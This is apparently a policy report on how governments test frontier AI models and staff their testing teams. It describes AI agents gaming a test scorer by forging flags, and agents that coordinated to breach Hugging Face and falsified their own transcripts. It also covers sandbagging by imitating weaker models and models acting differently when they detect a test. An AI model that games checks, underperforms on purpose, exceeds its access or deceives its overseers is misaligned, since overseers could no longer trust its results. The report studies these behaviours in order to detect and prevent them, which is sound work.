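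Refusals are usually obvious from the transcript, but Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training against open refusals might produce a model that accepts a dangerous task and then does it badly. A failed attempt to delete dangerous knowledge could have the same effect. An evaluator testing a version with reduced safeguards might mistake this poor performance for a lack of ability, so it should ask how the developer made that version.

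An evaluator can conclude that a model lacks an ability only after ruling out other explanations for its failure. Showing that a model can't do something is therefore much harder than showing that it can, since one genuine success is enough to prove an ability.

### Why a score may be high

A high score may also be misleading because the model may have memorised the answers. Only the developer can search the training data for them, but the evaluator can write new versions of the tasks and see whether the score falls.

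A model with internet access may also find the answers online during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that when a model recognises a benchmark and retrieves its answer key, the score partly measures skill at web research. Network logs and full transcripts can reveal this, and an evaluator that runs the practice network itself will have most of these records.

Cheating the scoring system can be harder to spot. In the ExploitGym runs, agents worked out within hours how the test generated its hidden "flags", so they could produce the right flag for any of their tasks without attacking anything. They didn't submit these flags because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the flags would have counted. The cheating would still have shown in the scores, because some tasks were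 impossible and no honest run could have scored much above 70%.

Letting models reason for longer may lead them to exploit faults in a test more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak tendency in this direction, although the size of the effect differed a lot between models. An evaluator that raises the token budget to draw out a model's full ability should therefore read more of the transcripts of successful attempts.

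### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a particular problem for tests of behaviour, such as tests of whether a model will deceive its users, because a model could behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

The best recent measurement is by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. Two of the colleagues work at AISI. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and tested whether 12 models could tell them apart. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, chosen from a pool of 20 to suit that model. One question was whether the output was more likely to go to a user or to someone scoring it. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would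 score 0.5.

The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. These models are several months old, and given this trend, current ones would probably score higher.

The study also found that earlier measurements had been less reliable than they looked. Differences between the models that wrote the real-use records accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the records' ratings, enough to change the ranking of the models under test. Questions chosen to suit one company's model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using real-use records written by models from the same family as the one being tested. They had to rely on public collections, which probably differ from any company's actual traffic. The developer has that traffic, so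 evaluators need its help to make a realistic comparison.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how often models notice a test unprompted, because asking a model directly may make it think about tests. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

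*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) explains that the evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added statements about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their answers. Schoen and colleagues, in work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, found that such reasoning made models less likely to take covert actions, so part of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may come from models noticing the test. Aranguri and Bloom found that reasoning about being tested raised refusal rates in one model, Kimi K2.5. The findings may differ because the effect depends on the model and the test, both of which varied between studies.

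Recognizing a test may also affect a model's behavior in ways that reading its chain of thought would not reveal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues, who found that knowledge about evaluations picked up in training could make models behave more safely without any mention of a test.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research when given the role of AI research assistant and opportunities to do so. It also tried to measure how often they recognised the test, both without prompting and when asked. A second AI model ran the conversations and could rewind one if the model under test refused or showed that it had noticed. Rewinding gives the evaluator another chance to present a convincing scenario, but it also splits one conversation into several branches.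 If a model notices the test in two branches out of three, the reported rate depends on whether the evaluator counts branches or conversations.

Sometimes evaluators are right to conclude that a test has failed to answer the question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. A government evaluator could do the same, although ministers may not like weeks of testing to end without a finding.

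### Models that fail on purpose

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluation. It distinguishes models that people train or instruct to underperform from models that do so because of their own learned objectives. Most experiments use models trained to fail, because researchers then know that the model is sandbagging.

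AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic used this approach in the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues describe. A red team made five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbaggers, which would do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless. The red team could also give the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

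In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers, because their odd behavior looked suspicious. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the 2.5 that coin flips would average.

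The red team's most effective method was to train a model to imitate a weaker model's outputs, so that its mistakes looked natural. Probing the model's activations for signs of deception worked better than reading transcripts, but double negatives made the probes less accurate.

Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test did restore all the sandbagging models to full performance. Some harmless models also improved, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This may not matter much to a government that mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because it needs the higher score regardless of why the first one was low.

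Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that fails only when a password is missing may be easier to fix than one with its own reasons to fail. They also note that the tests had clear correct answers and that the sandbaggers all came from one base model. Training also requires a correct example, which an evaluator may not have for a task that nobody has solved. Even so, the experiment affects what evaluators should ask for. In the request for Model X, fine-tuning was the first thing AISI could give up, which would be a poor concession if anything suggested that the model was holding back.

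*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses an older idea that needs no special access, borrowed from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing will get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is about one in 7,000, so a person who does that badly almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them.

When the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of falling below chance. In the follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B answered E or F 58% of the time. An evaluator could look for such a pattern, but a more capable model could probably avoid it. Neither this check nor the check for below-chance scores works for hacking tasks, because they have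 no answer options and a guess almost never succeeds.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers some reassurance about those tasks. The researchers wrote prompts that made models more aware that they were being tested and more likely to underperform. In programming tasks, however, models stated in their reasoning that they would do badly and then wrote correct code. Stronger models may be better at underperforming deliberately. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that CAISI, METR and Apollo Research all lack the time and model access to test for these problems rigorously.

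### The version tested and the version released

A result applies to the version the evaluator tested, and customers may get a different one. The models that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI says those protections would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident is good evidence of the models' capabilities and tendencies, but weaker evidence of what a customer could get them to do.

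The model may also change between the test and the launch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing more often as its training went on, which shows how much behavior relevant to testing can shift before a model is finished. UK AISI notes that after release, new tools or fine-tuning by customers can add abilities that nobody tested.

Only the developer can say for certain whether the released weights are the ones it supplied for testing. An evaluator can get a written statement from the developer, which is more credible in the EU because the developer risks a fine there if it gives a misleading answer to a formal request. The evaluator can also rerun a few tests through an ordinary customer account, but this detects only large differences. With 30 attempts at each version and a success rate near one half, the two scores would have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance became an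 unlikely explanation.

### From an ability to a risk

Even an evaluator that has settled all this and knows what a model can do does not know how much harm will follow. To judge what GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on AISI's hardest range means for a British hospital, someone has to work out who could get the model without its safeguards, how well the hospital defends itself, and whether the likely attackers could already break in without AI. The government knows most about the hospital and the attackers, while the developer knows how often people try to misuse the model and how often its filters stop them.

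An attacker's success rate can matter less than the number of attempts, which no test of the model alone would predict. If a new model doubled the chance of success from 1% to 2%, and was so cheap that criminals made ten times as many attempts, the number of successful attacks would rise twentyfold.

UK AISI wants to define in advance which results would put a model above a dangerous threshold, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome score afterwards. AISI also advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. The NCSC's advice to reassess defences after the Astra result was a modest precaution, and the result amply justified it. Ordering the model's withdrawal would require a much better estimate of the harm.

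### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed example of outsiders checking a developer's explanation followed OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from its own staff, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation.

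OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

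The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report says that agents expected Hugging Face to hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. The investigators agreed that some agents were looking for solutions, but concluded that most were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it. This correction is useful because hiding the solutions better would not have removed that motive.

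They nearly based their findings on a small part of the evidence. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace them to the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

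OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. They traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity. They discovered only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false results for commands. The cases they found were all small, obvious trials, but they may have missed more skilful ones.

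*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, examines how to ensure useful results now that leading companies have promised to let outside evaluators into their operations. The first two visits show why this is difficult. The investigators were inside the building, had unredacted transcripts and could talk to staff, but most of the relevant activity was missing from the material they had. Their access produced good evidence only after they measured how much was missing and OpenAI agreed to fill the gap.

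The table shows how far the terms of the investigation can support different conclusions.

| Conclusion | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents worked together on the attack | Strong | The messages and transcripts confirm each other, and the investigators checked that they were nearly complete |
| Most agents wanted to learn how to cheat the scorer | Fairly strong | The investigators had the raw reasoning, but relied on AI agents to find and summarise most of it |
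| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Weak | A few serious cases could have escaped the searches |
| The main model would behave this way in other settings | None | The investigators could not test it, and the question was out of scope |
| OpenAI responded well and has fixed the problem | None | Both subjects were out of scope |

The AI agents that analysed the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for about 5% of the attack. METR reports that they made errors and tended to view the agents they were studying charitably. The investigators did not catch the analysing agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if they had.

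A company's right to redact a report does little to weaken the findings that are published. But when the report doesn't mention a problem, readers can't tell whether the investigators found nothing or had to leave something out. The investigators addressed this by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and editing, though they stood by their substantive claims.

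The public has only OpenAI's account of the most awkward part of the story. Agents began using an improvised message board in May, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, and they decided not to stop it. The agents' activity brought down an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the route they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate.

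OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It deserves credit for publishing dates that embarrass it, and it hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. But the outside investigators did not see its report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. To find out whether the company had been careless, a regulator would have needed the internal alerts, staff messages and the right to interview the people who let the test continue.

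### Checking a developer's explanation

A government evaluator will more often face a smaller dispute. Suppose Model X solves 3 of 30 hacking tasks, although its predecessor solved 15. The developer says a fault in its service made requests keep timing out that week. This may well be true, and the evaluator can check it in several ways.

An evaluator can begin with the raw logs. If only five of the 27 failed attempts contain a timeout, timeouts cannot explain the result, because even if all five had succeeded, the total would be only eight. Logs are more convincing when the evaluator recorded them itself. If they come from the developer, the evaluator can use METR's method and look for a random sample of known events in them to estimate how much is missing.

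It can then repeat the run after the developer has fixed the service. If the model solves 4 of 30 this time, the explanation has failed. A model as good as its predecessor, with an even chance at each task, would do that badly about once in 34,000 runs. The developer should write down the score it expects before the rerun, since an explanation given afterwards can be made to fit almost any result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something similar on a larger scale, with assessments designed to verify or falsify developers' safety claims.

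Running the predecessor again in the same week, with the same tools, would help locate the problem. If its score also drops, the fault is probably in the service or the test. If only Model X does badly, the cause is probably the model or how the evaluator is using it. A score that matches the predecessor's does not rule out sandbagging, because imitation of a weaker model defeated the blue team in the sandbagging game.

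Evaluators can also include tasks whose results they can predict. If a model fails easy tasks that every recent model solves, the set-up may be broken or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Any "success" on an impossible task must come from a mistake or cheating. To test their own methods, evaluators can have a colleague hide a model trained to sandbag among ordinary ones. If they can't find it, they should be cautious about concluding that Model X isn't sandbagging.

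Finally, a second evaluator can test the model with its own tasks and software, ideally before learning the first evaluator's result. This guards against mistakes in AISI's tools, but not against a fault that affects both teams, such as the developer sending both the wrong version of the model. Disagreements between the evaluators are worth publishing. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several evaluators and let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company's own staff.

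## Building a government team with its own skills

To check a developer's explanation, a government needs people who can read raw logs, rerun a test and notice when the numbers are inconsistent. It can pay outsiders to do much of the testing, but its own staff have to decide which tests to order, judge whether the work is good enough and reject it if it isn't.

### Skills to keep and skills to buy

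Government staff must keep the job of choosing which harms to test, because the choice draws on classified intelligence and a contractor has reason to recommend the tests it already sells. They must also keep the authority to stop a test. In the July 2026 incident, AISI's own security team stopped the runs.

Governments need their own experts in elicitation and statistics because people who have never done this work can't easily tell when others do it badly. Suppose a contractor reports that a model failed all ten attempts at a hard hacking task, each limited to 10 million tokens. An experienced official would ask what happened with a higher limit and would know that ten failures don't rule out a fairly high success rate, while an inexperienced one might well treat the report as good news.

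If government staff can rerun a small sample of a contractor's tasks with their own tools, they will catch many of the serious mistakes without repeating all the work. If they can't, the government depends on the contractor much as it would otherwise depend on the developer.

A government can more easily contract out work that is large but simple to specify, such as building a practice network, timing human experts or recruiting beginners for an uplift study. It can also hire a virologist for the few weeks a year when it needs one.

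IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a much larger CAISI, has estimated the cost of such a mix. Its full plan would cost $84 million a year, including about $7 million for contracts and grants (10% of staff and overhead costs). Few staff would work on tests of general ability, which companies already do well, though CAISI would still run and check some of them. Other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security, would help build the chemical, biological and nuclear tests. IFP also expects people outside government to do much of the research on hidden backdoors in models.

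AISI funds outside research as well as doing its own, and has more than £15 million for grants. The UK government says AISI's Alignment Project offers researchers up to £1 million each, along with up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon's AWS. Amazon has signed the EU's code for developers of general-purpose models, so part of this research relies on credits from a company in the industry that AISI tests.

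### Money, people and computers

| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 | €46.5 million to begin with |
| All staff | About 250 in August 2025 | Less than a third of AISI's number | More than 140, for all its tasks |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Spread over small teams | Most of the 36 to 40 or so people in the safety unit |
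| Who can apply | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical jobs | US citizens | EU citizens |
| Recruitment in late 2026 | Exceptions to normal hiring rules available | None of its six teams hiring at the end of September | About 40 posts planned for 2027 |

Britain's AISI has by far the largest budget, at £66 million (about $88 million) a year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a figure of £360 million (about $480 million), but this is presumably a total for several years, since it would cover more than five years at the annual rate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News puts it at about eight times. Both are roughly right, and they differ because Transformer counts the American loan as part of CAISI's funding and ABC News leaves it out.

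That loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays to upgrade federal technology. It covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The latter ended in September 2026, so CAISI's funding may now be back to $10 million. The president has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for a minimal version of the centre, able to run basic tests but with little capacity to work with industry or other countries. One bill would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. Another draft bill would authorise $100 million, but Transformer judged in July that it had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

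CAISI's headcount is hard to establish. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so if AISI still had 250, CAISI would have about 80 at most. The budget suggests fewer, because IFP estimates that a senior technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing. CAISI could have more staff than that if some are junior or on loan from other agencies.

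UK AISI also has priority access to the government's AI Research Resource and its programme for the largest supercomputers, together worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers also use these machines, but priority access lets AISI run large open-weight models without asking developers for capacity. Even IFP's $84 million version of CAISI would have only about $6 million a year for computing.

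The AI Office's total headcount is a poor guide to its ability to test models, because most of its staff do other work under the AI Act. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, cites an official answer to the European Parliament that puts the safety unit at more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Departures or a different way of counting might explain the gap.

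McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may be the same posts as the roughly 40 jobs advertised in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which also seeks lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on its 2027 budget. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

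Some evidence suggests that AISI's extra resources improve its results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. However, companies choose what to put in those documents, and AISI may have had more time with the models. CAISI also found two serious faults in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which shows that a small team can find problems the developer has missed.

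### Pay

No government pays close to what the developers pay. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at very low rates. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily get packages worth more than $1 million a year, more than eight times the highest of those salaries, and a few have been offered hundreds of millions.

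The top of the standard American federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, about a fifth of such a package. The British government offered up to £174,000 (about $232,000) for a director general for AI and emerging technology, who would run a large part of a department (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*).

Some people join government teams despite the pay cut. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left Google DeepMind to join it, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who was CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. People who have already earned well at a developer can presumably afford a few years in government more easily than a recent graduate with a seven-figure offer.

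Higher government pay would probably help most with engineers who are good but not famous. They repair broken tests at short notice, and a difference of $50,000 might decide whether they stay. Trying to match the developers' largest offers would be pointless, since a single $100 million package is more than AISI's whole annual budget.

### Ways around the normal hiring rules

Slow recruitment can lose a government as many candidates as low pay. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that AI specialists are used to starting a new job within about a week of applying. The AI Office's latest call for applications closed on 8 September 2026 for jobs starting in 2027, so applicants face a wait of at least 16 weeks. They must also pass an EU selection test and know a second EU language. Transformer reported in 2025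 that some applicants to the Office had taken other jobs while they waited, and that pressure to balance nationalities slowed hiring further.

The law normally requires the British civil service to hold a fair and open competition for each job, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates hiring, can grant exceptions. AISI asked the commission for help in 2024, and the two bodies tried out "class approvals", which let AISI make a limited number of appointments without seeking approval for each person. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it hired. The commission judged that the pilot worked, raised the limit and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

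The Civil Service Commission publishes details of the most senior or best-paid cases. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 such appointments at AISI between April and October 2025. Pay Band 2 is normally the level of a director, a senior civil service rank, but several of the 15 were research or software engineers. AISI could evidently pay skilled engineers at a senior manager's level without making them run a department.

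These exceptions save time, but a public body that doesn't have to advertise a job openly may end up choosing from people its staff already know, and in frontier AI many of those people have worked at the same few companies. All 15 appointments were also temporary, approved for 24 months. Unless AISI extends them or hires the same people through a normal competition, they will all end between about April and October 2027, including those of its heads of testing and alignment.

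The AI Office's new staff will get one-year contracts, which it can extend to six years in total. Fixed terms make it easier to recruit people who don't want a career in the civil service, and let a government change its mix of skills as models change. But people may leave just as they become most useful, and someone with six months left has to think about their next employer, which may be a company whose model is being tested. Public bodies also compete with each other for staff. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, and one of the Office's early safety specialists had come from AISI.

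In the United States, CAISI can pay above the standard limit through special schemes for senior scientists or by hiring outside the ordinary civil service system. Every large salary leaves less money for other posts, which matters on a budget of $10 million. At IFP's rates, paying ten people an extra $100,000 each would cost about as much as hiring three more technical staff.

Another option is a secondment, in which a person works for the government temporarily and then returns to their employer. Britain's competition regulator borrowed 12 lawyers from private law firms in 2025, for five to eight months each. None of AISI's 15 appointments was a secondment. That was probably wise, at least for people from AI developers, because an engineer on loan would test the products of their employer or its competitors, and would return with knowledge of the government's tests. Secondments from universities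 would carry less of this risk.

CAISI can also borrow people from other agencies and, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, from universities and national laboratories. The laboratories employ experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons who would be very hard to hire directly. But the lender can call its people back in a crisis, when CAISI would need them most. The Department of Energy, which owns most of the laboratories, also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so a borrowed scientist may have ties to the industry. IFP calls such loans stopgaps that would not be enough even for its minimal version of CAISI.

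### CAISI's leadership in 2026

CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* reports that the early British and American institutes both made hiring people with experience at frontier AI companies a key performance indicator. In 2026, CAISI apparently lost a director because of that kind of experience.

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer says the White House removed him four days into the job, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of the company. The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk two months earlier.

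The Commerce Department gave a different account. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had chosen someone else while he was still completing the formalities of joining. The accounts differ on whether he had really started, but nobody in either account questions his competence.

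His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall was in charge in June when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's two best models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

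On 20 July the department confirmed that Fall was leaving after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official saying the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had announced Fall as "the next Director". Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. In early November, ABC News reported that there was still no permanent director and that the centre had also lost other staff.

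An acting director who also runs a much larger agency has limited time to recruit, argue for money or reassure staff who have offers from industry. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, covering areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and the security of AI agents. None of them was hiring when NIST last updated the page, on 30 September 2026. The shortage of money could explain this as easily as the lack of a permanent director. One team still accepts researchers through a National Academies fellowship programme, which takes applications twice a year.

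Burns's removal may also deter other candidates. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned how at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If a past employer's quarrel with the White House can end an appointment in four days, a researcher with a secure job has a good reason not to apply.

### Building skill without a developer's permission

A team can learn a great deal from open-weight models. Because the weights are public, evaluators can train the model further, examine its internals and run as many attempts as their computers allow, and no company can read their logs or cut the test short. This gives them practice with methods that need the deeper access developers rarely grant. For example, the AISI experiment on models that fail on purpose used versions of the open-weight model Llama.

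CAISI's official mandate includes testing Chinese models for their abilities, security weaknesses and possible backdoors. NIST published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The centre has also evaluated models from DeepSeek and, with AISI, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In *CAISI Letter*, US senator Budd (2026) calls for more of this research, cites the DeepSeek evaluation and argues that the centre's work helps American companies that build models and benchmarks.

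This work also seems easier to publish. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June, yet the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July. An unflattering report on a Chinese company is unlikely to embarrass the White House or cause CAISI to lose access to American models.

Practice on open-weight models has limits. These models still trail the best closed ones, so the most alarming abilities will usually appear first in models the team can't download. The team also can't learn how to attack a company's filters and account monitoring by running the bare model on its own machines, so it has to ask the developer for access to them or work through a customer account.

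Evaluators can also write their own tests before they have a model to run them on. Someone who has built a practice network knows which shortcuts a model might find and can recognise a suspicious success more quickly than someone who bought the test. Models have quickly outgrown AISI's hacking tests. IFP therefore looks far too optimistic, at least about hacking, in assuming that such tests can last many years without major changes and that the engineers who build them can move to other work. If a government dismissed its test builders after the first set, models would soon score near 100% and it could no longer tell from the scores which model was more dangerous.

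AISI publishes much of the software it uses. The best known is Inspect, a toolkit for writing and running evaluations that anyone can use and change. Outside users can find faults in it, and researchers who have used it elsewhere need less training when they join AISI. Other institutes can rerun a test in the same way and compare results. AISI has to be more careful with the tasks, because a developer could train a model on published solutions, deliberately or by accident. Publishing the toolkit while keeping the newest tasks secret avoids most of that risk.

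Institutes in other countries can share the work. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have bodies similar to AISI. One could specialise in biology while another built hacking ranges, and each could check some of the other's results. CAISI and AISI have an agreement to share research and testing. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, which shows how quickly politics can disrupt such a partnership. Even so, both teams keep the methods they had already exchanged.

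Some of this exchange happens in public. NIST has asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on CAISI's draft guide to uplift studies. A small team in another country could use the guide to avoid some of the mistakes CAISI made while learning the method.

### How many testers? An illustration

Suppose that a government wants to test every major release from six developers, such as CAISI's five partners and Meta. Each developer releases four models a year. The government tests each model for three risks, say hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and assigns four people to each risk for four weeks:

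6 developers × 4 releases × 3 risks × 4 people × 4 weeks = 1,152 person-weeks

If a full-time tester works 44 weeks a year after holidays, training and illness, the government needs about 26 testers. The inputs are assumptions, and the number of testers is sensitive to them. The costs below use IFP's figure of $350,000 per person.

| Plan | Person-weeks a year | Testers | Staff cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
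| Four releases from each developer | 1,152 | 26 | $9.2 million |
| Six releases from each developer | 1,728 | 39 | $13.7 million |
| Four releases, with half tested for only one risk | 768 | 17 | $6.1 million |

Four releases a year may be too few for the busiest companies. Anthropic had launched at least five models or pairs of models by the end of September 2026. The third plan is a reasonable way to save money if half of the releases are minor updates, but someone has to decide which ones are minor before testing them, and will be tempted to accept the developer's description.

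The first plan would use nearly all of CAISI's $10 million before any spending on computing. AISI could staff the plan with about a quarter of its technical team. The AI Office would need more than half of its current safety unit, which also has to examine developers' documents and investigate possible breaches of the law.

The plan is also optimistic in assuming that work will be spread evenly. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released one model and OpenAI released two. Testing all three in the same four weeks would take 36 people, ten more than the plan provides. The government could give each model fewer testers, start some tests late or bring in outsiders at short notice. Bringing in outsiders works better if the government has already trained and cleared them.

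These figures exclude research, new tests and management. At the ratios IFP uses, 26 testers would need three or four support staff. If all 26 were on two-year terms and nobody stayed longer, 13 would leave each year. Allowing 13 weeks for each replacement to learn the job would add another 169 person-weeks a year, or nearly four more full-time posts.

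## Using outside evaluators

When its own team is too small or lacks a skill, a government can bring in publicly funded research centres, or private companies and non-profits that test models professionally. It can also use embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Any of these groups could work this way, as could the government's own staff.

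| | Private and non-profit evaluators | Publicly funded research centres | Embedded assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Very high in the best groups, but there are few of them | Strong in cybersecurity and defence, with varying experience of frontier models | Depends on the team, though contact with internal systems and staff helps a lot |
| Speed | Fast once the two sides have a contract | Contracts and secure sites already exist, but another reviewer takes time | Slow to set up, then quick to follow up a problem |
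| Secrecy | Classified tests need security clearances that staff may lack | High | Good for the developer's secrets, poor for a government's secret tests |
| Conflict of interest | Many need developers' money or goodwill | No money from developers, but a dependence on the sponsoring agency | The developer controls the door, and friendships may form |

Private evaluators may not be free when a government needs them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators may have to take staff off pre-release tests to do embedded work. For example, if METR had sent six people to work at a developer for months, they couldn't help a government test a model released unexpectedly during that time.

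### Private auditors or public testers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want private auditors, both companies and non-profits, to do most of the checking. They argue that publishing more information cannot settle whether a developer is safe, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also think developers should not assess their own safety, so someone independent has to examine the confidential material. They don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the expertise, capacity and agility for that.

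The paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company, because a model may do well in every test and still cause harm if thieves can copy its weights or managers ignore a warning. It also proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit has established. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more internal information and take less on trust. At level 4 they could rule out any serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

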